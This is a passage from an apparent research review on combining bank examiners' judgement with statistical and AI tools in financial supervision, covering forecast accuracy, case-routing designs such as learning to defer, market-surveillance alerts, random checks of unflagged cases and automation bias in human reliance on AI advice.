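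|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | AUC | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| | Flags that are right | 27.6% | 29.5% | 50.3% |
| In 2 to 3 years | AUC | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| | Flags that are right | 8.4% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| In 4 to 5 years | AUC | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| | Flags that are right | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

For failures within one year, adding the accounts to the rating does not improve AUC, but it raises the share of correct flags at the top of the list from 28% to 50%. The two measures can differ this much because failures are so rare. The bank failed within a year in only about 0.3% of the quarterly records, and AUC hardly changes when a few hundred sound banks drop out of the top of a list of many thousands. The share of correct flags matters more to an authority that can send extra examiners to only a few banks.

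A forecast can also have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. According to Correia and colleagues, a forecast based on ratings alone can catch almost 90% of the failures within a year while wrongly flagging about 5% of the other banks. If 29 of 10,000 banks were about to fail, it would catch 26 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, or about 19 for every correct warning.

At longer horizons, banks' accounts predict failure better than the rating does, and adding the rating improves the prediction less. Loan growth alone, with an AUC of 0.738, predicted failures four to five years ahead better than the rating did. The banks that had grown fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, but examiners rated them only slightly worse than others. In slides from February 2026, Correia and colleagues describe ratings as "reactive, rather than proactive". They offer two explanations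 for the small difference in ratings. Examiners may overlook the risk, as investors do, or they may see it but hesitate to act, because holding back a healthy, growing bank by mistake does economic and political damage. A tool that flags rapid loan growth would help mainly in the first case.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of failures suggests. Most of these banks failed during the 2008 crisis and its aftermath, many because of property loans, so the forecasts were tested mainly on one crisis. A combination of examiners and models that worked then might do less well on failures like Silicon Valley Bank's.

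### Is one year's warning a low bar?

Tomy (2026), commenting on this research at a Columbia University conference, argued that predicting failure a year ahead proves little because formulas using a few accounting ratios have done it well for decades. Examiners may also give the worst rating only once anyone can see that the bank will fail, perhaps to protect their own reputations, in which case the rating would give no early warning.

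The ratings of failing banks partly support this view. In the last year before failure, 70% of the ratings were a 5 and only 7% were a 1 or 2. Over the five years before failure, 52% were a 1 or 2. Many of these banks may have been sound five years earlier, but rapid loan growth had already made some of them risky.

The gain from combining the two sources is harder to explain with this argument. If ratings only repeated what the accounts already showed, adding them should not have raised the share of correct one-year flags from 30% to 50%. Correia and colleagues conclude that ratings contain some soft information that has not yet reached the accounts. However, their model used only three kinds of figures, and examiners may simply have noticed bad loans or thin capital that it left out. Testing the ratings against a modern model with hundreds of variables would help settle this.

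### When supervision changes the outcome

Supervisors help decide which banks fail and when, but all of these tests treat failure as a fact about the bank alone. Supervisors give troubled banks far more attention. Correia and colleagues found that examinations were an average of 177 days apart in a failing bank's last year, compared with 415 days for all banks. More than 80% of the banks that failed had faced public enforcement action, compared with 35% of the others. Some troubled banks recover because of this attention, so correct warnings about them look like false alarms.

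This makes examiners look worse than a model, even when the two are equally good. In an invented example, 20 banks would all fail if nobody acted. Examiners warn about 16 of them. The authority also runs a model, but doesn't act on its results. The model flags 16 banks too, including the four that the examiners missed and 12 that they caught. The authority acts on the examiners' 16 warnings and saves eight of those banks, including six of the 12 that the model had also flagged.

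| | Would fail without action | Fail after action |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 20 | 12 |
| Caught by examiners | 16 (80%) | 8 (67%) |
| Caught by the model | 16 (80%) | 10 (83%) |

An authority that replaced its examiners with the model would lose the warnings that saved eight banks. Anyone who sees only the right-hand column will miss this and conclude that the model is better.

Closures distort the comparison in the other direction. US authorities usually decide when a failing bank closes, so if they give a bank a 5 and close it some months later, the rating will look like an excellent forecast. The two distortions could explain part of the pattern in the ratings' accuracy. Closures make the ratings look more accurate shortly before failure, while over four or five years successful intervention has more time to make correct warnings look wrong.

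A natural experiment shows how much supervisors can affect whether a bank fails. State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, and federal examiners are stricter. When the 2008 crisis began, some banks therefore had a stricter examiner than others because of the rotation schedule. Correia and colleagues estimate that stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4%. It also led to closures about a year sooner and cut the deposit insurer's losses by about 9% of the failed bank's assets, but it reduced lending. A model trained on such failures therefore learns partly how strict the supervisors were.

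Supervision changes the model's inputs too. In a revised summary of their research, Correia and colleagues report that authorities usually close banks based on hard information about their capital, but supervisors partly produce this information by making banks recognise losses. Corrections after examinations accounted for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years.

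The researchers also repeated one forecast with the figures that banks had first submitted, before any corrections. The one-year AUC fell only from 0.933 to 0.929, so the corrections mattered little for ranking banks. But this does not show how the model would perform without examiners, because banks that expect an examination may report more honestly from the start, and losses that examiners uncover appear in later reports.

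### What examiners add when they depart from a formula

In *Noisy Experts?*, the 2024 study of how individual examiners differ, Agarwal and colleagues reduced the problem of intervention by looking at loans that banks had already made when they were rated. They tested whether the part of each rating that the bank's figures could not explain predicted how those loans later performed. A harsh rating can make a bank lend more carefully, but it cannot change who has already borrowed. They also checked the bank's next rating. If a harsh rating only made banks safer, the next one should be better than expected, so a worse one suggests that the examiner had seen a real problem.

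The evidence covers US banks from 1998 to early 2020. The cleaned sample has 14,679 examinations by 2,407 lead examiners, according to Repullo (2025), in *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise*. When examiners rated a bank worse than its figures suggested, more of its loans went bad and its next rating was worse. Ratings also predicted changes in a bank's condition better than a simple formula using only its figures. This supports the view that examiners have useful soft information.

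A remaining weakness is that examiners can press a bank to reclassify doubtful loans, and both of the study's measures of bad loans include some that depend on such a classification. A harsh examiner may therefore add to the recorded bad loans that seem to confirm the harsh rating.

The 2024 version did not compare examiners with advanced algorithms because the researchers thought AI was improving too fast for the result to stay informative. In the revised version, *Weighted Noise*, Agarwal and colleagues include machine learning and report that algorithms beat examiners' ratings in narrow forecasting tasks but did not reproduce the ratings themselves. An algorithm trained to predict one outcome has an advantage over a rating that has to cover everything from capital to management. Since the algorithms did not reproduce the ratings, examiners may be adding something of their own, but part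 of what they add is noise.

Agarwal and colleagues base their case for moderate limits on judgement partly on a simple test. They combined the examiners' own component ratings using fixed weights, and the result predicted changes in loan performance better than the examiners' overall ratings did. In this approach, examiners supply the observations and a formula adds them up, which needs no advanced AI.

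Agarwal and colleagues go further and argue that examiners who depart most from the formula add noise without predicting any better. Repullo thinks they should soften this claim because the difference it rests on is only marginally significant. The average lead examiner in the sample conducted only six examinations, too few to judge one person's habits with much confidence.

In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied when examiners depart from a formula, using 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each rating from the previous rating, the company's accounts and, for publicly traded companies, market data. These predictors explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. The previous rating is itself an examiner's judgement, so this result does not show that accounts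 could replace most of an examination.

The remaining differences averaged 0.22 of a grade. Since the researchers rounded predictions to whole grades, at most 22% of ratings departed from the prediction. The departures were larger where examiners could learn more than the public:

- Examinations on the bank's premises produced departures 0.027 of a grade larger than remote ones, mainly at companies without publicly traded shares.
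- Examiners based more than 50 miles away stayed 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction than those within 25 miles.
- Ratings of publicly traded companies were 0.042 of a grade closer to the prediction than those of other companies.

These differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if examiners pick up soft information during visits. Tomy objects that the unexplained part of a rating also includes random noise and anything the researchers left out of their formula. Tomy also criticises the two-step calculation, in which researchers first predict the rating and then study what is left over. The May 2026 version of the study reports similar results from a one-step calculation, which answers the second criticism but not the first.

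Larger departures from a model are not necessarily more accurate either. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that after unexpectedly lenient ratings, the share of bad loans was 0.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 1.3%. If examiners had been lenient because they knew something good about a company, its later loan losses should have been lower than usual. The examiners may have been wrong, or their leniency may have encouraged risk-taking. Either way, an authority has reason to check lenient overrides of a model with particular care.

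Examiners' standards also seem to drift together. Ratings were on average 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted during the 2008 crisis and 0.08 of a grade harsher in 2014. They were lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. An authority could use a benchmark to detect such drift, which comparing examiners with one another would not reveal. But Beyhaghi and colleagues fitted their benchmark to data from the whole period, so nobody could have used it in 2007. Some of the apparent drift may also come from changes in how the same financial ratios related to a bank's safety.

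At the European Central Bank (ECB), software produces a risk score from reported data, and supervisors may adjust it within limits. Buch (2025), in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*, describes a forthcoming ECB study of how supervisors adjust the overall score. They adjust it often, usually in ways that make it more stable over time, and they tend to respond alike to signals such as rising bad loans. Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, takes this as a sign that their judgement is not arbitrary. But supervisors who respond alike can also make the same mistakes, and a more stable score is worse if the bank's condition is changing fast. Buch reports no results on whether the adjusted scores predict trouble better than the automatic ones.

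### What examiners' written reports add

A rating summarizes weeks of work in one digit, but the written report contains much more information. In a 2022 Federal Reserve study, Cowhey, Lee and colleagues used software to measure how positive or negative the language was in examination reports. They then tested whether this tone predicted what happened to the bank, after accounting for the ratings and other factors.

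For most components, the tone of the report's section predicted later outcomes. A more negative section on asset quality predicted more problem loans, and a more negative section on earnings predicted lower profits. The tone of the section on capital predicted capital ratios only for weak banks. The tone of the section on management predicted supervisory actions, but this is weaker evidence of foresight because the authority that writes the report also takes the action.

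An authority that gives its early-warning model only the final ratings probably discards some of what its examiners found. Two banks can both have a 2 for asset quality even when examiners sound relaxed about one and worried about the other. Measuring tone is a crude way to use a report, and a current language model could pick out the specific concern, such as loans to one struggling developer, which might add more to a forecast. But Goodhart's law applies here too, because examiners who knew that software scored their words might start to write differently.

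### From combined data to working supervisors

These studies show that examiners' information and a bank's accounts are more useful together, at least when a formula combines them. None of the studies is a controlled trial with working supervisors. An examiner who sees a model's score may do worse than the formula, since in the general experiments described earlier, people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

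Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap, because ratings and examination reports are confidential. Each of the large US studies had at least one author who worked at the Federal Reserve, which gave the researchers access to the data. Few people without such ties can check the results.

A trial that gave a model's score to a randomly chosen half of an authority's examiners would be slow because banks rarely fail. At the average US failure rate of the past two decades, an authority with 5,000 banks would see about 15 failures a year. It would need about 100 failing banks in each group to have a good chance of telling a detection rate of 75% from one of 90%, which would take about 13 years.

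The trial would get an answer much sooner by tracking loans than by waiting for banks to fail. A year is long enough to see how many borrowers fall behind on loans the bank already held when it was examined. The trial would have to count only missed payments, because examiners can influence how a bank classifies a loan but not whether the borrower has paid.

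## Which cases should go to the machine and which to the analyst?

A formula that combines examiners' ratings with banks' accounts needs both for every bank. An authority rarely has enough staff for that, so it has to decide which cases its analysts will assess and which to leave to the tool alone.

An authority can divide the work in three main ways. In a flag-and-investigate design, the tool ranks all firms by risk and analysts work down the list as far as their time allows. In a triage design, the tool closes the clear cases by itself and passes the doubtful ones to an analyst. In a double-assessment design, the analyst and the tool assess every case separately, and someone reviews the cases where their assessments differ.

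Each design misses different errors. Analysts who investigate only flagged firms can dismiss false alarms, but they never see the firms that the tool missed. Under triage, mistakes in the closed cases go uncorrected. Double assessment exposes every error except those that both the analyst and the tool make, but it takes the most work.

### A worked example with 5,000 firms

Suppose an authority supervises 5,000 firms, of which 50 are unsound. Its tool catches 80% of the unsound firms and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. It flags 40 unsound firms and about 248 sound ones, or 288 in all. Only about one alarm in seven is right, because sound firms outnumber unsound ones by 99 to 1. If a crisis made 500 of the firms unsound, the same tool would raise 625 alarms, and 64% of them would be right.

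An analyst who assessed all 5,000 firms would catch 70% of the unsound ones (35) and wrongly suspect 10% of the sound ones (495). This analyst is worse than the tool on both counts but can still catch unsound firms that the tool misses. If their errors are independent, as we assume for now, the analyst would catch 70% of those firms.

If the authority acts when either the machine or the analyst raises an alarm, it misses an unsound firm only when both miss it. That happens with 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the 50 unsound firms, so the authority catches 47. Both clear 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the 4,950 sound firms, so about 718 get a false alarm. If the authority acts only when both raise an alarm, it catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the unsound firms, or 28, and about 25 sound firms get a false alarm.

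Flag-and-investigate gives the same result as requiring both alarms, since the authority acts only on flagged firms that the analyst confirms. But the analyst assesses 288 firms instead of 5,000.

The other two designs need further assumptions. For triage, suppose the tool closes the cases of 3,712 firms as clearly sound, three of them wrongly, and the analyst decides the other 1,288. For double assessment, suppose the 712 disagreements are settled by a second analyst who is equally skilled and whose errors are also independent.

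| Design | Assessments by analysts | Unsound firms caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 40 | 248 |
| Analyst alone | 5,000 | 35 | 495 |
| Flag and investigate (both alarms needed) | 288 | 28 | 25 |
| Triage | 1,288 | 33 | 124 |
| Act on either alarm | 4,712 | 47 | 718 |
| Double assessment | 5,712 | 41 | 94 |

Double assessment does better than the tool alone on both measures, but it requires 5,712 assessments. Flag-and-investigate requires far fewer, but it catches fewer unsound firms than the tool alone because the analyst wrongly clears 12 of the 40 that the tool found.

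### What correlated errors change

An analyst and a tool that rely on the same quarterly returns will often be wrong about the same firms. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5 among both unsound and sound firms. By the earlier formula for shared errors, about 8 of the 50 unsound firms then get past both, compared with 3 if the errors were independent. Acting on an alarm from either one catches 42 unsound firms, only two more than the tool alone, and still adds about 308 false alarms to the tool's 248.

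Correlation also makes the analyst much less useful as a filter. When the authority requires both the tool and the analyst to flag a firm, false alarms rise from 25 to about 187, because an odd ratio that misled the tool now misleads the analyst too. The number of unsound firms caught rises slightly, from 28 to 33, because the analyst more often agrees with the tool when it is right.

### Staff time and the cost of a missed case

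Leaving staff time aside, the choice among requiring both alarms, using the tool alone and acting on either alarm depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If the errors are independent, using the tool alone catches 12 more unsound firms than requiring both alarms but produces 223 more false alarms, or about 19 for each extra firm caught. Acting on either alarm catches another 7 firms but adds 470 more false alarms, or about 67 for each. The authority should therefore require both alarms if a missed case does less than 19 times the harm of a false alarm, act on either if it does more than 67 times the harm, and use the tool alone if the ratio is in between.

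With a correlation of 0.5, the tool alone does best over a much wider range, from about 8 to about 128. There is less reason to pay for an analyst's opinion on every firm when the analyst tends to make the same errors as the tool.

Staff time often determines the choice before other considerations do. If an assessment takes two days and an analyst works 220 days a year, a supervisor needs about 3 analysts for flag-and-investigate, 12 for triage, 43 for acting on either alarm and 52 for double assessment. Staff also have to follow up the alarms, and acting on either alarm produces 765 of them.

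An authority can assess different kinds of firms in different ways. The failure of a large bank may do hundreds of times the harm of a needless inspection, which would justify two separate assessments. Triage may be enough for small payment firms.

Any way of dividing cases has to suit the staff. In the theoretical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), some workers who are short of time give AI tasks they would otherwise have done themselves, even though they are poor at checking its output. If an authority sends each analyst twice as many cases as they can assess, analysts may therefore sign off on the tool's judgements without checking them properly.

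### Learning to defer

In the worked example, a fixed threshold decided which firms reached the analyst. Learning to defer replaces the threshold with a model that is itself trained to choose between answering and passing the case on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the goal as a loss, a number that training should make as small as possible:

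L(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

Here *x* is the information the model has about a case, *y* is the correct answer, *h*(*x*) is the model's answer and *m* is the analyst's. The rule *r*(*x*) is 0 when the model keeps the case and 1 when it passes it to the analyst. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is the share of cases that end in a mistake, counting the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the analyst's on those it passes on.

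The best possible rule is for the model to pass a case to the analyst whenever the analyst is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. Suppose the model gives a 75% probability that the property lender is sound, and examiners are right about 85% of such lenders. The model should then pass the case on. If the authority also counts the analyst's time as equivalent to 0.15 of a mistake, the examiners' 85% falls to 70%. That is below the model's 75%, so the model should keep the case.

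Computers cannot easily minimise this loss directly, because a count of mistakes jumps when the model changes slightly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "pass on" as one more possible answer and train the model on a smoother loss for each past case:

−log *p*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log *p*(pass on)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term rewards a high probability on the truth. The second applies only to cases that the analyst got right, and rewards a high probability on passing them on. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the smoother loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out a gap in this guarantee: with a restricted type of model, training may fail to find a perfect division of labour even when one exists.

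A simpler method trains the model by itself, estimates how often the analyst is right, and gives each case to whichever is more likely to be right. But the model then cannot specialise. Suppose a simple model could learn to judge either property lenders or consumer lenders well, but not both, and the analysts are excellent on property. A model trained alone would compromise and be poor at both, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule could leave property to the analysts and concentrate on consumer lenders. In simulations of this kind, the standard version of Mozannar and Sontag's method did no better than the simpler one. A version that ignored the cases the expert got right when training the model's own answers was about six percentage points more accurate than the simpler method.

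However, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that specialising makes the model worst at the cases it would normally pass on. If the property examiners are ill or busy with a crisis, the model has to judge property lenders that it never properly learned to assess.

The basic loss also does not account for the analyst's time. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, on labelling photographs, the simulated expert copied the mistakes of real people and was right 95.2% of the time. Their method, learning to defer, reached 96.3% accuracy by passing 48% of the photographs to the expert, while the simpler method reached 95.1% by passing on 21%. A supervisor short of staff might reasonably refuse to more than double the human work for a gain of about one percentage point.

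### Tests with a limited team of fraud analysts

Researchers have tested deferral with limited staff on fraud alerts, using simulated analysts who represent firms' own fraud staff, not financial supervisors. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and a team of 50 such analysts. Applications arrive in batches, and each analyst can take only a set number from each batch. One missed fraud counts as much as about 19 false alarms.

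The study compared two ways of using the team. In both, a model declines the riskiest 5% of applications, analysts review the next riskiest up to their capacity, and the system accepts the rest. One method assigns the analysts' cases at random. The other learns from past decisions which analysts tend to err on which kinds of case, and assigns the whole batch to minimise the predicted loss. The table shows the range of losses across staffing levels and batch sizes. The model alone had a loss of 918.

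| Team | Random assignment | Learned assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard analysts | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Analysts strongly swayed by the model's score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Analysts who look at few details | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Analysts biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Adding analysts helped everywhere, but assigning cases with a trained model beat assigning them at random only for teams with simple, predictable habits. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts miss them. Letting analysts take half of each batch instead of a fifth made almost no difference under random assignment, so most of the benefit came from the riskiest cases.

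The team swayed by the model's score was about as accurate as the standard analysts, but when cases were assigned at random, it reduced the model's loss by about 40% less because it tended to repeat the model's mistakes.

The 2024 study by Alves and colleagues got better results with learned assignment. Its method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. It estimates how likely each of nine simulated analysts is to be right, then searches for the best way to assign a whole batch of cases within everyone's workload limits. This cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The experiments gave the model and each analyst roughly a tenth of the cases, so they tested who should get which case but not how many cases people should see.

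The main obstacle for supervisors is a lack of data. The method learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, while the average lead examiner in the US study of examiner differences conducted six examinations. For bank examinations, a simple rule that sends the riskiest cases to whoever is free is probably as good as a learned one. Learned assignment is more promising where analysts clear many similar alerts.

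A fixed limit on cases is also a crude description of human capacity. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models analysts whose accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. Each case the system passes on affects how well the analyst judges the next one, so the system may do better to keep an easy case and save the analyst for a hard one. This work also relies on simulated people.

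### Alerts in market surveillance

Market surveillance is the part of supervision most like a fraud team's work. BaFin, the German supervisor, uses an alert system called ALMA to find suspicious trading. According to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024*, BaFin added a machine-learning algorithm in May 2024 and trained it on more than 1,500 records of suspicious trading patterns that BaFin had investigated over the previous five years.

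BaFin's president, Mark Branson, said in June 2025 that the system's results had become more accurate (Sims, 2025, *German financial watchdog*). The annual report does not give the number of alerts or the share that proved right, but it does show whether BaFin dropped the investigations it closed or referred them to prosecutors or its own fines unit.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market manipulation: closed | 33 | 50 | 46 |
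| Market manipulation: referred | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| Insider dealing: closed | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Insider dealing: referred | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Share referred | 44% | 26% | 38% |

The share rose in 2024 but stayed below its 2022 level. These figures are weak evidence for or against the algorithm, since many of the investigations closed in 2024 probably began before BaFin introduced it. They also measure BaFin's suspicions rather than guilt. Of the 84 market abuse proceedings that prosecutors, courts and the fines unit completed in 2024, 11 ended in a conviction.

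Older figures show how much filtering happens before an investigation. BaFin's *Market abuse analysis* records that the authority analysed 811 transactions in 2017 and found signs of abuse in 241, or 30%. Most of these analyses started with a firm's report of a suspicious transaction, so people or software at the firms had already made a first selection.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) argues against judging its surveillance by such ratios. *Information on insider dealing* (2023), its reply to a freedom-of-information request, describes alerts as leads, sets no fixed rate at which they should become cases, and accepts different levels of false alarms for different alerts. One case may come from a single alert or from dozens of alerts and firms' reports. This approach is sensible when analysts can discard bad leads quickly. But an authority that does not track how its leads turn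 out cannot know whether a new algorithm has improved them.

### Checking cases the tool did not flag

An algorithm trained on past investigations learns from cases that someone chose to investigate. *Only one-fifth of US insider trading caught* (Simpkins, 2021) reports an estimate that four times more insider trading occurs than US regulators catch and prosecute. If the undetected trades look different from the detected ones, an algorithm trained on known cases will keep missing them.

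The problem can then reinforce itself. Suppose the tool flags mainly property lenders, so examiners visit property lenders and find bad loans there. The next version of the tool is trained on the results of those visits and associates bad loans with property lenders. Bad loans to shipping companies never enter the data because nobody looked for them. The tool's record of correct alarms still looks excellent, since it doesn't count the loans the tool missed.

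Anomaly detectors are one partial remedy. They need no past cases, so they don't repeat old choices about what to investigate. *A machine learning approach to support decision in insider trading detection* (2024), a study involving Consob, Italy's securities regulator, proposes two such detectors for investors' trading. But unusual trading is often innocent, and some insiders may trade in ordinary ways.

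A steady flow of alerts does not show that a system works either. The law firm A&O Shearman describes an FCA example in which a coding error meant a firm's software might miss insider dealing in rarely traded instruments. Nobody noticed for years, because the software still produced alerts for frequently traded ones. Staff found the error only while investigating a concern the trading desk had raised.

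To find such gaps, an authority has to examine some cases that the tool did not flag. BaFin's checks of company accounts, which do not depend on an AI tool, show how much this can reveal. In 2023 and 2024, BaFin found errors in 11 of the 15 examinations it completed because of a specific suspicion, and in 14 of the 73 it completed on a sample basis. Examinations based on suspicion were far more likely to find errors, but the sample uncovered more cases with errors in total. The sample may not have been purely random, so the figures cannot be projected onto all listed companies.

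Random checks work less well for rare events. In the worked example, 10 unsound firms are among the 4,712 that the tool did not flag. If analysts examine 200 of these at random, they have a 65% chance of finding none of the 10. If they find none, the group could still contain up to about 70 unsound firms, at the 95% confidence level.

The authority can learn more from 200 checks in two ways. It can sample more heavily just below the tool's threshold, where missed cases are more likely, as long as it records each firm's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. If analysts check 150 of the 1,000 firms just below the threshold, each unsound firm they find represents nearly seven in that group. The authority can also look for under-recognised loan losses, which are more common than unsoundness. If 10% of the unflagged firms seriously under-recognise their losses, analysts who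 check a random sample of 200 will find about 20 of them and can estimate the true rate to within about four percentage points.

The results of random checks also go out of date. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that past outcomes alone cannot guarantee that a tool's current automatic decisions are safe. The data so far would look the same whether the decisions with unknown outcomes were all right or all wrong, so an authority has to assume some limit on how fast the tool's error rate can change.

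Deng turns this into a rule for a firm's fraud team. The team randomly checks some of the decisions that the tool makes alone and calculates a cautious upper estimate of its error rate. It then adds an allowance that grows with the average age of the checks, and lets the tool decide alone only while the total stays below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, the upper estimate is 0.6% and the allowance is 0.1 percentage points a month. If the checks are three months old on average, the total is 0.9% and the tool may continue. At five months the total is 1.1%, and analysts take over the cases until newer checks are available.

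These checks take up some of the staff time that automation was supposed to save. Deng simulated the checks on two sets of payment data and one of cryptocurrency transactions, assuming that the tool's error rate did not change. In the cryptocurrency data, the tool decided 81% of cases alone, but analysts still reviewed 43% of all cases. More than half of those reviews were checks on the tool's decisions. Too few checks delayed automation, and too many eventually increased the workload.

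Supervisors face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If the authority with 288 alarms has time for only 288 assessments and uses 30 of them for unflagged firms, its analysts must skip 30 alarms. At the average rate, about four of the skipped alarms would concern unsound firms, and the analysts would have confirmed about three of those four. The real loss should be smaller, because the analysts can skip the alarms that the tool ranks lowest.

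## Why do people fail to catch AI errors, and what helps?

Flag-and-investigate, triage and double assessment all depend on analysts noticing when the tool is wrong. Analysts can rely on the tool too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure these failures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Analysts can also mistake the tool's agreement for independent confirmation, stop looking carefully because the tool is usually right, or lose the skill to check it.

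Most of the evidence comes from medicine, with some from auditing and public administration. Auditing is the closest of these to financial supervision, because auditors also judge figures that a firm's managers may want to present too favorably.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when an analyst accepts a false alarm about the property lender. They make errors of omission when they miss problems that the aid did not flag, such as the lender's dependence on a single group of depositors.

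Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw only its answer were wrong 66% of the time, and the online participants 76%. The wrong suggestions caused some of these errors, since people who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer on such questions.

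Other experiments suggest that people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. In a public administration study cited in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They found no automation bias, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. But participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers who tested a mock crime-prediction system also trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional judgement.

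An examiner who distrusts property lenders might likewise accept a false alarm about one and dismiss a correct alarm about a shipping lender. However, these studies concerned snap judgements about people and places, whereas an examiner spends weeks with a bank's files. Over that time, the examiner may find contrary evidence but may also become more attached to a view.

### Rejecting right advice

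Overruling a tool can make an examiner's review less cautious, even though it may feel like the careful choice. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers describe how experienced auditors discounted high-quality advice from specialists who used AI, then became less sceptical and accepted more aggressive estimates from management. Similarly, an examiner who dismisses a correct warning about the property lender's loan losses is left with the lender's own figures.

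The researchers attribute part of this resistance to discomfort with the idea that digital expertise might outrank traditional accounting expertise. In the first of their two experiments, they had some auditors write about their strongest professional skills, to test whether feeling secure in their own expertise would make them more open to the advice (Gies College of Business, 2026).

People who know a subject well are not always good at judging when to trust an AI's advice about it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI. One strong team relied on it too little and one weak team relied on it too much, while middling teams balanced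 their reliance best.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act names no other psychological bias. A warning about over-reliance alone could make an examiner who already dismisses AI output too readily even more dismissive.

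*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how experts weigh AI advice. (Nikhil Agarwal is not the Sumit Agarwal who studied bank examiners.) The researchers had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with the AI's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They treated the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

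The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%. So they had useful information of their own, and someone who combined it perfectly with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

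To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds before

A person who weighs independent evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1, but the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. Suppose an examiner puts the property lender's chance of distress at 20%, and independent evidence from a tool should raise it to 80%. If the examiner weighed evidence as the radiologists did, the estimate would rise to only 38%.

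### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI made some of the radiologists' judgements worse. This happened when the AI's probability was neither high nor low, and when radiologists had been confident that a condition was absent. Giving the AI too little weight cannot fully explain this, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough should still end up closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues could reproduce the pattern only by assuming that radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

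*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how much it matters that the human and the AI judge independently. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. After one positive result, the chance of disease is 6.5%. Two independent positive results raise it to 83%, but if the AI repeats the doctor's reading, it stays at 6.5%. The same arithmetic applies to an authority looking for a few failing banks among thousands.

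The paper builds a theory of this mistake, correlation neglect, around an overlap parameter λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Suppose a tool estimates the property lender's losses from its overdue loans, its collateral values and its developers' sales, all equally informative. If the analyst already knows the first two, λ is 2/3. An analyst who treats the tool's estimate as independent counts those two twice, and the expected squared error is

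1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Each τ is a precision, which is higher when estimates cluster more tightly around the truth. τ₀ is the precision of what anyone would expect before looking at this bank, τ_H is the precision of the analyst's information, and τ_A is the precision of the tool's information. The first term is the error if the two sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The table applies the formulas with τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 2/3. It shows expected squared errors, so lower is better.

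| Tool's precision | Analyst alone | Tool alone | Analyst with tool, ignoring overlap | Analyst with tool, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
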